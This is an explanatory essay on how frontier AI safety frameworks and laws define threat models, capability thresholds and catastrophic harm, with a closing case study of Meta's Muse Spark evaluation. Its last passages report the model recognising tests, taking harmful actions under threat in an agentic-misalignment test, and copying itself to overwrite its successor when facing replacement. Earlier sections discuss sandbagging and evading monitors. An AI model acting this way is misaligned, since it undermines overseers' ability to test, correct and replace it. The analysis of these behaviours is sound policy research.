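# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks state their threat models

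## What a safety framework is and what a threat model does in it

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify and address severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The frameworks cover a small number of large-scale harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers deal with more ordinary failings under other policies. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

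Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises to strengthen safeguards or reconsider whether to continue. The research organisation METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A threshold is based on a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute.

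### Where the frameworks came from

METR, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It proposed that a developer write down what level of AI capability it can safely handle with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those measures improve. METR offered this as a first step that companies could take on their own, but wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a week before METR put its proposal online. OpenAI followed later that year with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

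Governments then took up the idea. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text, in which each company agrees to list its thresholds, explain how it decided on them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. This comes close to promising a threat model, though the text doesn't use the term.

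As of December 2025, METR counted twelve developers that had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's March 2026 analysis for the research centre GovAI, gives the same number. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI are among six Seoul signatories that had published no such framework when METR compiled its index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. The total depends somewhat on which organisations are included. METR's list omits Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, two Chinese organisations that have written a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites version 2.0 of that framework.

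Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that the California law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

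### If the model can do X

The core of a framework is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place before releasing it or, for some abilities, before developing it further.

METR's original example is a language model that could give a would-be terrorist detailed guidance on laboratory protocols for making biological weapons. Before deploying it, the developer would have to make sure that no user could get such help, whether by monitoring use, restricting access or training the model to refuse. It would also need information security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could get around the restrictions. If the developer could not prevent users from getting such help, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not prevent theft,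 it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

In practice the frameworks set two conditions, one inside the other, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls them "nested if-then commitments". In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates an "enabling capability threshold" from a later test of acceptability. Crossing the capability threshold means only that the model could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk is low enough for deployment or further training. A model can therefore cross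 a capability threshold and still go on sale, as several have.

The conditional form has a political advantage, which METR stressed from the start. People who think AI could soon be catastrophic and people who think it is too early to worry can agree to the same commitment, since it applies only if a model gains the dangerous ability. Developers also don't have to implement safeguards against abilities that no model has yet.

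This if-then approach has two weaknesses. The first is testing. METR warned in 2023 that the science of testing for dangerous abilities was very new, and that tests might miss early signs of danger or raise constant false alarms. The second is that crossing a threshold obliges the developer to pay for costly safeguards or even to pause, which gives it a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

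Developers have loosened their commitments about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic at first committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. In the second version of its policy, it widened a narrow emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment and changed some of the stronger future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, while keeping those already in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that OpenAI's and Google's frameworks also take rivals' conduct into account. METR anticipated this competitive pressure in its 2023 proposal, which allowed a developer to continue in some such cases, but only if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was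 no longer safe.

### Threat models, pathways and uplift

Threat modelling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts ask how various actors might use a model to do severe harm, then map the pathway, the chain of steps from an AI capability to that harm. For a biological weapon, the steps include choosing an agent, acquiring materials and equipment, producing the weapon and releasing it. A threat scenario describes one specific case, including the kind of actor and the outcome. Analysts can work backwards from a catastrophe to the abilities it would require, or forwards from a model's capabilities to how someone might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Analysts draw on expert surveys, workshops, simulated crises and the history of comparable technologies. There is little direct evidence, since most of the harms have not happened.

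Uplift is how much more likely or able an actor is to cause harm with the model than without it. The baseline is the situation "without it", for instance the tools that were available in a given year. If one measures ability as the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with baseline tools).

Few developers attach numbers to either term, but the subtraction is implicit whenever a framework refers to "meaningful" or "significant" help.

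A threshold needs a threat model because a capability does no harm by itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also requires someone to misuse them and a vulnerable target. Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards once its model scored 80 per cent on a virology exam, without explaining why. Nobody could tell whether 80 was too high or too low, or whether virology was the right subject. The people the developer worries about might already know enough virology but fail in the laboratory, in which case a model could score 95 per cent and change very little. But if they lack written troubleshooting advice, a model could become dangerous at 60 per cent.

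Stating the pathway to harm gives people a basis for arguing about where a threshold should be. Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. A mistake about the path puts the threshold in the wrong place, and so can a change in the world. If suppliers of synthetic DNA began to screen every order, for example, a step that used to be easy would become hard, and only someone who knew why the threshold was set there could tell whether it should move.

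### Five parts of a threat statement

Frameworks express their thresholds in such different ways that it helps to take each one apart. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) does something similar for biological weapons, distinguishing among other things the expertise of the actor, the size of the uplift and the baseline. Five parts serve for most harms: the actor, the obstacle the actor faces, what the AI adds, the outcome, and the baseline. Here is an invented threshold that contains all of them:

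> The model can write and debug attack code for industrial controls. This lets a small criminal group with no engineers cut off a city's water for a week. The group could not have produced such code with the tools on public sale in January 2024.

| Part | In the invented threshold |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small criminal group with no engineers |
| Obstacle | The group cannot produce attack code for industrial controls |
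| What the AI adds | Writing and debugging that code |
| Outcome | A city without water for a week |
| Baseline | Tools on public sale in January 2024 |

Changing any one part changes what the threshold means. If the actor were a national intelligence service instead of the criminal group, the threshold would have to be set at something harder than writing the code, because the service already employs people who can do that. This is why some developers set separate thresholds for novices and for experts.

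What the developer should test depends on the obstacle. If the group fails because it can't write the code, the developer can recruit people with no engineering background, give half of them the model, and compare how the two halves do against a replica of the controls. But if the main difficulty is getting into the waterworks' isolated network, the trial could show a large effect on coding and still provide almost no evidence about the risk to the city's water. The same problem arises in biology. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and no access to dangerous materials. It concludes that crossing its standard biosafety threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

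The word "lets" in the invented sentence leaves open how much the model helps. It could raise the group's chance of success from 1 per cent to 3, or to 60. Every biosafety threshold that the Forum examined describes this degree of help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what it means. Jackson and colleagues make the same complaint about "meaningful uplift", which identifies the right concern but sets no quantity that anyone could enforce. The outcome is also a matter of degree, since an hour without water is a nuisance but a month could be a disaster.

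The baseline is probably the part that can cause the most trouble, though it looks like a technicality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the group's chance of success was 2 per cent with the tools of January 2024, and that safeguards apply to any model that adds more than 5 percentage points. Three developers then release models in turn, raising the chance to 6, 10 and 14 per cent. Against the fixed 2024 baseline, the second model adds 8 points and crosses the threshold. If each developer instead compares its model with the best tool already on the market, each model adds only 4 points and none crosses the threshold, although the group's chance of success has grown sevenfold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

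Fixed baselines have their own defects. They hold a careful developer to a standard that its competitors may ignore, and they do not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. They also become harder to measure against. Jackson and colleagues observe that as AI becomes part of ordinary tools, it gets difficult to find out what attackers would achieve without it, and researchers may have to recruit participants for experiments instead. Some frameworks use a fixed year as the baseline, while others compare a model with whatever is currently available.

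In some threat models, the actor is the AI system itself. METR's 2023 proposal included the case of a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new conditions. The obstacle to such a model might be the security of the developer's own computers. In these threat models, the AI's contribution is the same as the actor's capabilities, and a baseline is hard to name because no earlier tool did anything similar.

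### Four kinds of threshold

A developer also has to choose what quantity to draw the line in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds, and the waterworks can illustrate each:

- A capability threshold names an ability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk unless the developer takes countermeasures, such as writing working attack code for industrial controls.
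- A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of the harm, for example one extra chance in ten thousand per year of a week without water.
- A compute threshold goes by the amount of computation that went into training the model, whatever the model turns out to be able to do.
- An outcome threshold starts from the intolerable result, the week without water, and asks whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it.

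Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the least directly tied to harm. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and a very large model may be harmless, so the Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter. Risk thresholds are the most directly tied to harm. Aviation regulators use them, setting a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have neither. Outcome thresholds are also tied to harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

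Capability thresholds have become the most common kind, largely because developers can already test for an ability but can't yet quantify the risk reliably. However, these thresholds can fail to account for how people will use a system after its release. A developer could also combine a risk threshold with a capability threshold by first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then using a threat model to estimate which ability would produce that much risk, and from then on testing only for that ability.

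## How developers decide which harms are severe enough to include

Before a developer can set a threshold, it has to decide which harms its framework covers. People can misuse a capable model in many ways, from committing petty fraud to starting a pandemic, and few of these would justify withholding the model. Developers therefore set a minimum severity, and some add further tests. The framework's commitments to delay a release or halt development apply only to harms that meet these criteria.

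### Definitions of severe harm

Of the four developers with the most detailed frameworks, only OpenAI gives figures for the harm. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and explicitly included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure stayed the same, but "many" became "thousands", so an attack that killed 300 people, which could have counted in 2023, no longer would. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

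Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no number. In the footnote that explains this, Anthropic says it has not adopted any statutory definition and deals with laws such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. The closest it comes to a measure of size is in another footnote, which defines the relevant novel chemical and biological weapons as those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's bar is far higher than OpenAI's, but its definition of catastrophic risk is hard to reconcile with the policy's own threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, because a chemical attack could kill a great many people without destabilising any global system.

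Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) grades harm as "severe" or "significant but not severe". Critical capability levels correspond to severe harm, and the lower "tracked capability levels", added in April 2026, correspond to significant harm. The glossary defines each kind of level by the grade of harm it could lead to, but does not define the grades. To be included in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), an outcome must have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The framework's cybersecurity outcomes refer to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", but it gives no figure for either.

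A developer that defines severe harm in words rather than numbers can include harms that can't sensibly be measured in deaths or dollars, such as the collapse of a government. But outsiders then have no way to show that the developer has left out a harm it promised to cover.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Severity is only one of the tests that OpenAI applies. In 2023 it chose its categories by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to set off. Since April 2025, a capability has become a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these five criteria. Four of them appear in the version Meta (2025) published two months earlier, and OpenAI added "measurable".

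A risk counts as plausible only if someone can describe a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. This excludes the general worry that a very intelligent model might do something terrible. It also excludes harms nobody has thought of yet, so OpenAI has to keep reviewing its categories. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI had promised an ongoing search for such "unknown unknowns".

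A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm. OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons in 2023 but has since dropped them, mainly because they fail this criterion. It argues that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, because the necessary expertise is secret and the law controls both information and equipment. It also cites physical barriers such as access to fissile material.

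An area passes the severity test if at least one plausible threat model in it reaches thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Areas with only smaller harms fail, however likely those harms are. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it judged that the risk did not fit its criteria, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

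An outcome is "net new" if nobody could bring it about "as described" with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline. The description includes the scale, the actor and the cost. If a skilled gang can already extort money from hospitals, a model that helps the same gang do the same thing at the same cost adds nothing new. If the model lets a lone beginner do it, or cuts the cost to a hundredth, the outcome is new. The criterion therefore excludes less than its name suggests, and how much it excludes depends on how narrowly the developer describes the outcome.

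Meta's 2025 wording compared an outcome with "existing tools and resources". Those tools include earlier AI models, so risk could creep up from one model to the next. In 2026 Meta added the words "without access to general-purpose AI", which removes the problem.

The last criterion requires that people feel the harm at once, or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. It excludes damage that builds up slowly and that society could still correct, such as a gradual decline in the quality of public information. AI self-improvement qualifies under the second half of the test. OpenAI calls it "potentially irremediable" because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities could be hard to track and its consequences hard to predict. Meta, which applies the same test, concedes that some catastrophic harms fail it because they unfold gradually or are partly remediable, and it leaves them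 to its other safety processes. This criterion is perhaps the least convincing of the five, because a slow harm can end up as large as a fast one, and people may not know whether a remedy is feasible until they try it.

### The objection to "measurable"

Four of OpenAI's criteria describe the harm, but "measurable" describes the state of testing. A risk could therefore be plausible, enormous, new and irreversible and still have no thresholds because nobody has built a good test for it. The criterion may also reward neglect, because a developer that never invests in a difficult test avoids the duties that would come with one. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations", so the maturity of the tests does help to decide which risks get the strictest treatment.

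OpenAI's answer is a second tier, which it calls Research Categories. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. There were five in 2025:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately performing differently in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
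- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For each of these categories, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, working on better tests and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews the results and can recommend moving a category up.

OpenAI already acts on some of these categories. If it finds that a model is sandbagging, it can work from a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability instead of the test score. A model that reaches a High or Critical threshold in any Tracked Category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself pursues harmful aims. OpenAI lists this requirement as its response to long-range autonomy. It also trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons, including nuclear weapons, and tests whether they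 do.

A Research Category is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI neglects a risk than to the charge that it has removed protections against it. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI sets thresholds in advance, tests every covered release, and bars the release of any model above the High threshold without sufficient safeguards. A Research Category has no thresholds and no deadline for deciding whether to make it a Tracked Category. For autonomous replication, that change is the only response OpenAI lists.

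Still, OpenAI has a reasonable case for the criterion. A promise to act if a model gains an ability means little when nobody can tell whether the model has it. Google, by contrast, sets a critical capability level for harmful manipulation even though it calls research on the subject "nascent". It labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. This keeps the harm inside the framework, but Google may struggle to apply the threshold.

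The difficulty of testing for a harm can narrow a framework's scope even when it isn't a formal criterion. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could automate research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, naming energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess" than the others.

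### Catastrophic and systemic risk in law

Since January 2026, developers in California have also had to work with a legal definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

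The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things, which Mayer Brown (2025) sets out:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

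An earlier draft of the bill's definition, which the California State Assembly analysed, required more than 100 casualties and counted "damage to rights in money or property". The final version halved the casualty threshold and replaced the phrase about rights in money. It also excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, as FindLaw's text of the matching definition in the state's whistleblower law shows. This exclusion resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, but it applies only to information a model provides, not to actions it takes.

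New York has enacted a similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this version aligns some key definitions with California's.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by a model's reach and by its effects on such things as public health, security and fundamental rights, with no minimum number of deaths or dollars. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with both the California law and the Code, sorts systemic risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;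 harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It includes manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* a year earlier. It also uses the California law's figures, but mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities", while the law counts serious injuries as well.

California's legal threshold is much lower than OpenAI's own. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at 200 billion dollars, OpenAI's definition requires 40 times as many casualties as California's, or 200 times the dollar losses. California treats 50 casualties as equivalent to 1 billion dollars, or 20 million dollars per casualty, while OpenAI's figures work out at about 100 million. A purely financial disaster is therefore less likely to qualify under OpenAI's definition, even allowing for its higher threshold overall.

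### A cyberattack that costs 2 billion dollars

Whether a risk is severe enough to include depends on whose definition one uses. For example, definitions differ on whether to include the risk that an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a shipping company's network and destroys its systems, costing 2 billion dollars but killing or injuring nobody.

| Definition | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
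| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | No | The loss is about a hundredth of 200 billion dollars |
| Anthropic | No | It threatens neither human survival nor global systems |
| Google | Unclear | "Severe" has no figure |
| Meta | Probably | 2 billion dollars is a "significant financial loss" |
| California | Yes, on one condition | More than 1 billion dollars must be damage to, or loss of, property |
| New York, from January 2027 | Probably as in California | The final Act follows some of California's key definitions |
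| EU | Probably | Large-scale cyberattacks are a systemic risk, with no minimum loss |

California's condition could decide whether a real attack qualifies. The attack would qualify if 1.3 billion dollars of the total were wrecked equipment and stolen funds. If that 1.3 billion were lost business instead, and only 700 million were wrecked equipment, the developer could argue that the attack doesn't qualify, though the phrase "rights in money" in the earlier draft might have made that argument harder. The lack of supervision matters just as much, because an attack in which a criminal gang directed the agent at each step would not fit the clause on cyberattacks, even with the same losses.

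A 2-billion-dollar attack on a shipping company would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but its framework may still cover the capability behind the attack. OpenAI applies its severity test to areas of capability, not individual incidents, and it includes cybersecurity because other attacks in that area could be far worse. Its High threshold for cybersecurity contains no damage figure. One of its criteria is whether a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and an agent that could destroy a shipping company's systems unaided might well cross the threshold. Google, by contrast, has set no tracked capability level for cyberattacks, so if it judged a 2-billion-dollar loss to be significant but not severe, no cyber threshold would correspond to it.

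OpenAI's definition can be wider than California's when losses are spread across many incidents. For example, 400 separate attacks costing 500 million dollars each would cause 200 billion dollars in damage. That total would plausibly count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, because OpenAI doesn't require the damage to come from one incident and its cybersecurity threat model is partly about models that increase the volume of existing attacks. None of the attacks would count under California's definition, because each causes less than 1 billion dollars in damage.

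## Starting from outcomes: Meta's list of catastrophes

Once a developer has decided how severe a harm must be, it still has to turn that harm into a threshold it can test. Meta's "outcomes-led approach" starts with a list of catastrophes and works backwards to the model abilities that could help cause them. Meta introduced the approach in version 1.1 of its framework (February 2025) and revised it heavily in version 2 (April 2026), which it was still applying in July 2026.

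### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta first names the outcomes it wants to prevent. It then holds workshops with internal and outside experts to work out threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome. For each scenario, it identifies the "enabling capabilities" a model would need. Finally, it tests whether a model has those capabilities and, if so, whether the model would make the scenario possible.

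The 2025 framework lists six outcomes:

- an automated break-in, from start to finish, to a company-sized network that follows security best practice
- automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders don't yet know about) in popular, well-secured software
- widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams on a large scale
- the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill
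- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities by highly skilled people

In the network break-in scenario, an attacker targets a fully patched network with state-of-the-art security, aiming to hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets. The model has to automate the whole operation: getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving from machine to machine, finding the sensitive data and copying it out. It must also do this quickly, or for much less than such services cost on the black market. Meta's example of an enabling capability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. In these security exercises, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

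Meta uses the first tests to rule the scenario out. If the model does badly on the challenges, Meta continues training it. If the model does well, Meta investigates whether the model could carry out the scenario itself, allowing for extra tools an attacker might attach to it. If the model appears able to, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers between the break-in and a catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and reassesses the model, which can then drop to a lower risk level. If it finds none, Meta stops development until it has adequate safeguards.

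This makes some sense, because a break-in at one company is not in itself a catastrophe. But it also means Meta could respond to a model that crossed its highest threshold by adding another condition to the threshold.

### The "uniquely enable" test

The 2025 framework has three risk levels. A model is "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. It is "high" if it gives significant uplift towards a scenario but doesn't enable anyone to carry it out, and "moderate" if it gives no significant uplift. Meta would stop developing a critical model, withhold a high one and release a moderate one. Meta set no numerical limits, arguing that the science of testing could not yet support them, and left the final judgement to senior staff.

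Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome. In 2025 it added that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The rating therefore depends on what other developers have already released. Suppose a rival releases a model that can automate the network break-in, and a month later Meta finishes one equally good at it. Criminals could carry out the attack without Meta's model, so Meta's model isn't critical, though it would have been if Meta had finished first. If both companies released their models on the same day, neither model would be critical, because criminals could use the other one instead.

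The "high" level doesn't reliably identify such a model either, because it is open to risk creep. The control group in Meta's uplift studies can use "existing AI models". If these include the rival's model, Meta could rate its own model "moderate" and release it.

One defence of this is that if criminals can already use a rival's model to break into networks, Meta prevents little harm by withholding its own, and honest users lose the benefits. The defence is weaker if the rival offers its model only through a monitored service while Meta plans to publish its model's weights, as it has often done. Meta can't recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas the rival can block a criminal's account.

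Meta also drew a conclusion from the uniqueness test that doesn't follow. It described each scenario as an essential part of the path to catastrophe. It reasoned that if a model did not uniquely enable that part, the part was "still a barrier" and nobody could use the model to bring about the outcome. This is true if the model can't carry out the scenario. But a model may also fail the test because other models can carry out the scenario too, and then the scenario is no longer a barrier.

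### What Meta changed in 2026

In version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta made "substantially contribute" its main test. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in the outcome, and it can be one even if a rival's model would have worked just as well.

| Level | Test in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
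| High | Gives significant uplift without enabling a scenario | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |

Meta thus made the upper levels easier to reach and weakened its response to models that reach them. The response changed less than the labels suggest, because the 2025 framework already allowed Meta to resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate mitigations.

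Meta now compares its cyber scenarios with what is feasible without frontier AI, but its definition of an uplift study still uses the old baseline, in which the control group has existing AI models.

Meta also reworded the three cyber outcomes, which now all specify large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It replaced the network break-in with a cheaper or easier cyberattack on a target that need only have the security typical of its kind. The weapons outcomes hardly changed, except that the one about high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents now includes chemical weapons.

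The largest addition is loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people can't direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta lists two failures of control rather than the disasters that might follow, many of which it considers unforeseeable. It chose these failures because its research found that many pathways to disaster involve them. One is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, either because AI development advances faster than testing or because behaviour in tests stops predicting behaviour in use. The other is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, because the model disables its monitors or learns to evade them. Here Meta largely starts from failed controls instead of harms, and assumes that such failures would eventually lead to a catastrophe.

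Meta marked a further group of outcomes for investigation, without giving them thresholds:

- radiological and nuclear weapons, where it considers access to materials a greater obstacle than expert knowledge
- deaths or destruction caused by AI in control of physical systems, such as swarms of commercial drones
- the loss of people's capacity to understand, review or override AI decisions, perhaps gradually as they come to rely on AI
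- the loss of the ability to contain an AI that copies its own weights elsewhere or acquires money and computing power

Meta says that the methods for testing these are too immature, so measurability limits its list much as it limits OpenAI's.

### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta first applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model high for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, and moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control.

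For the weapons outcomes, Meta and the consultancy Faculty looked for points where a real attacker would probably get stuck. They wrote 44 tasks about these bottlenecks, covering chemical threats, biological threats and the practical execution of an attack. If a model's answers earned at least half the available points on average, Meta counted the task as "possibly enabling".

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
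|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta ran the tasks without internet access or other tools, so it regards the results as a lower bound. It could not rule out that an unprotected Muse Spark would substantially contribute to an attack, and it rated the model high. Anyone could download an open-weight model that did about as well, which would have given Meta a good argument against at least the critical rating under the 2025 test, but not under the new wording.

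Meta then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse. The assistant refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a biosecurity test. The framework's illustrative minimum for that test is 80 per cent. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and released the model.

Meta did not fully assess Muse Spark for the outcome about novel biological weapons. It thought the model might pose similar risks, but said a future deployment would trigger the full assessment. Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products, and Meta assumes that skill with biological design software matters most when a model can operate it directly, for example through an API (an interface for outside programs). The model was already rated high, so a full assessment would not have raised the rating, but it might have shown that Meta needed different safeguards.

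In cybersecurity, Muse Spark did well enough on capture-the-flag challenges to require harder tests. It solved 19 of 27 tasks from the security firm Irregular that each tested a single attack skill, but completed none of the firm's ten scenarios that required a whole attack across several machines. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise describes a model that handles individual techniques but can't yet combine them into a full operation.

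Meta's test for the fraud outcome fits its threat model less well. Charlemagne Labs, which studied the economics of scams for Meta, found that AI could help scammers most with tasks other than persuading victims, such as hacking and reconnaissance. But the fraud test measures how well a model persuades a sceptical simulated victim. Meta acknowledges that persuasion may not be what limits scams, and says it included the test because nobody was measuring persuasion in long conversations. It relies on its other cyber tests to cover hacking.

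On loss of control, Meta judged that Muse Spark was not good enough at research to make AI development move faster than its testing. The model won a medal in 15.8 per cent of its attempts at a set of machine-learning competitions, and Meta treats 60 per cent as a warning sign. The evidence about whether tests predict real behaviour is harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined, and warned that this made Apollo's results on the model's behaviour difficult to rely on. Meta followed up and found that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

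Muse Spark also took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of cases in Agentic Misalignment, a test that puts a model's goals or survival under threat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The framework's illustrative limit is 50 per cent. The framework is dated 7 April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced it the next day together with Muse Spark's safety report, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose the limit before it knew the score.

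Apollo also tested one of the outcomes that Meta had marked for investigation. It strongly prompted Muse Spark to pursue a goal, then let the model discover that Meta was going to replace it. Muse Spark often copied itself to another server and overwrote its successor. Meta published this result but did not use it directly in the rating because it considers the test too artificial. Meta may be right, but its decision shows that a model can do something alarming on an outcome marked for investigation without affecting its risk level.

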